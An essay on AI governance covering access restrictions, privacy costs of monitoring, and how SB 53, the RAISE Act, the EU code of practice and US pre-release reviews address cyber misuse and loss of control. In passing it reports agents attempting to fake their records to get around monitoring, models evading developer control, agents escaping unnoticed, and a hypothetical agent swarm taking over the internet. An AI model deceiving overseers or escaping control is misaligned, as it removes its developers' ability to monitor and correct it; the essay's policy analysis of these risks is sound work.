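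A rule that stops only a few leading companies will cover a shrinking share of the developers who can reach a given level of performance, because AI keeps getting cheaper to develop. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

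A partial pause could also reduce defenders' head start. If open models are six months behind closed ones, and the closed companies stop for six months while everyone else continues, the open models might catch up. Defenders would then have no early access to the next dangerous ability. A pause that covered all leading developers would avoid this, but governments would have to agree on it and check that companies complied.

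People also disagree about how urgent this is. Johnson describes an essay in which Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it doesn't explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police. His criticism of that scenario is fair, but the case for slowing down doesn't depend on it, since an agent could do a lot of damage without taking over the whole internet.

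### Who controls access, and who can watch?

Restricting access to strong models gives a few companies and governments a lot of power over everyone else's security. Anthropic, for example, decides who counts as a legitimate defender and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

Governments can overrule the companies, too. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that selected organisations regained access later that month, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as US organisations. A hospital in another country may face the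 same attackers, but a decision in Washington could leave it without the best defensive tools.

Open models are one protection against this, because no company or government can switch off a copy that someone already has, but that also makes them dangerous. Giving more vetted users access is a compromise, and it would be fairer if more people outside the companies helped decide who gets it.

Monitoring has a different drawback, which is the loss of privacy. To catch a spy who splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces, a developer has to keep and examine conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. Security teams' conversations can be especially sensitive because they may describe unfixed flaws. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now closely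 connected. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control. These measures should help those organisations, but they won't do much for ordinary users.

### What do the rules cover?

Most companies' safety measures were still voluntary at the start of 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn such practices into law.

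California's SB 53 covers both risks. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
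- evaded the control of its developer or user

The part about weapons is close to artificial expertise. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which resembles the test for uplift. The part about evading control is about loss of control. The part about unsupervised crimes could cover either risk, because a thief might launch an agent to steal and leave it unsupervised, or an agent might start stealing without instructions.

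This definition leaves out some serious misuse. The Binance theft probably wouldn't qualify despite its size, because people seem to have directed it throughout. The law focuses on unusual disasters, and ordinary fraud mostly falls under other laws.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they handle dangers from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The Hugging Face breach might not have counted, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to fake their records might meet that standard, though a company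 could easily argue that they don't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A short deadline is particularly useful for loss of control, because the developer may be the only one who knows that an agent has escaped, but it doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the escape.

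In the European Union, most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act has relatively little on people misusing agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse. It also argues that the Act's rules on human oversight suit agents badly, because people use agents to avoid supervising every step.

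The US federal framework of 2026 is narrower. A June executive order invited companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Participation is formally voluntary, but Lawfare argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI amounts to a licensing system in practice. The Next Web reports that the reviews cover cyber risk in certain closed models. Such reviews could help against hacking, whether it results from misuse or loss of control, but they would miss agents that do harm during development.

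So far, the framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models. Reviewing these models before release would be especially valuable, because that is the last chance to keep a dangerous one from spreading. But many of the strongest open models come from China, and their developers have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme.
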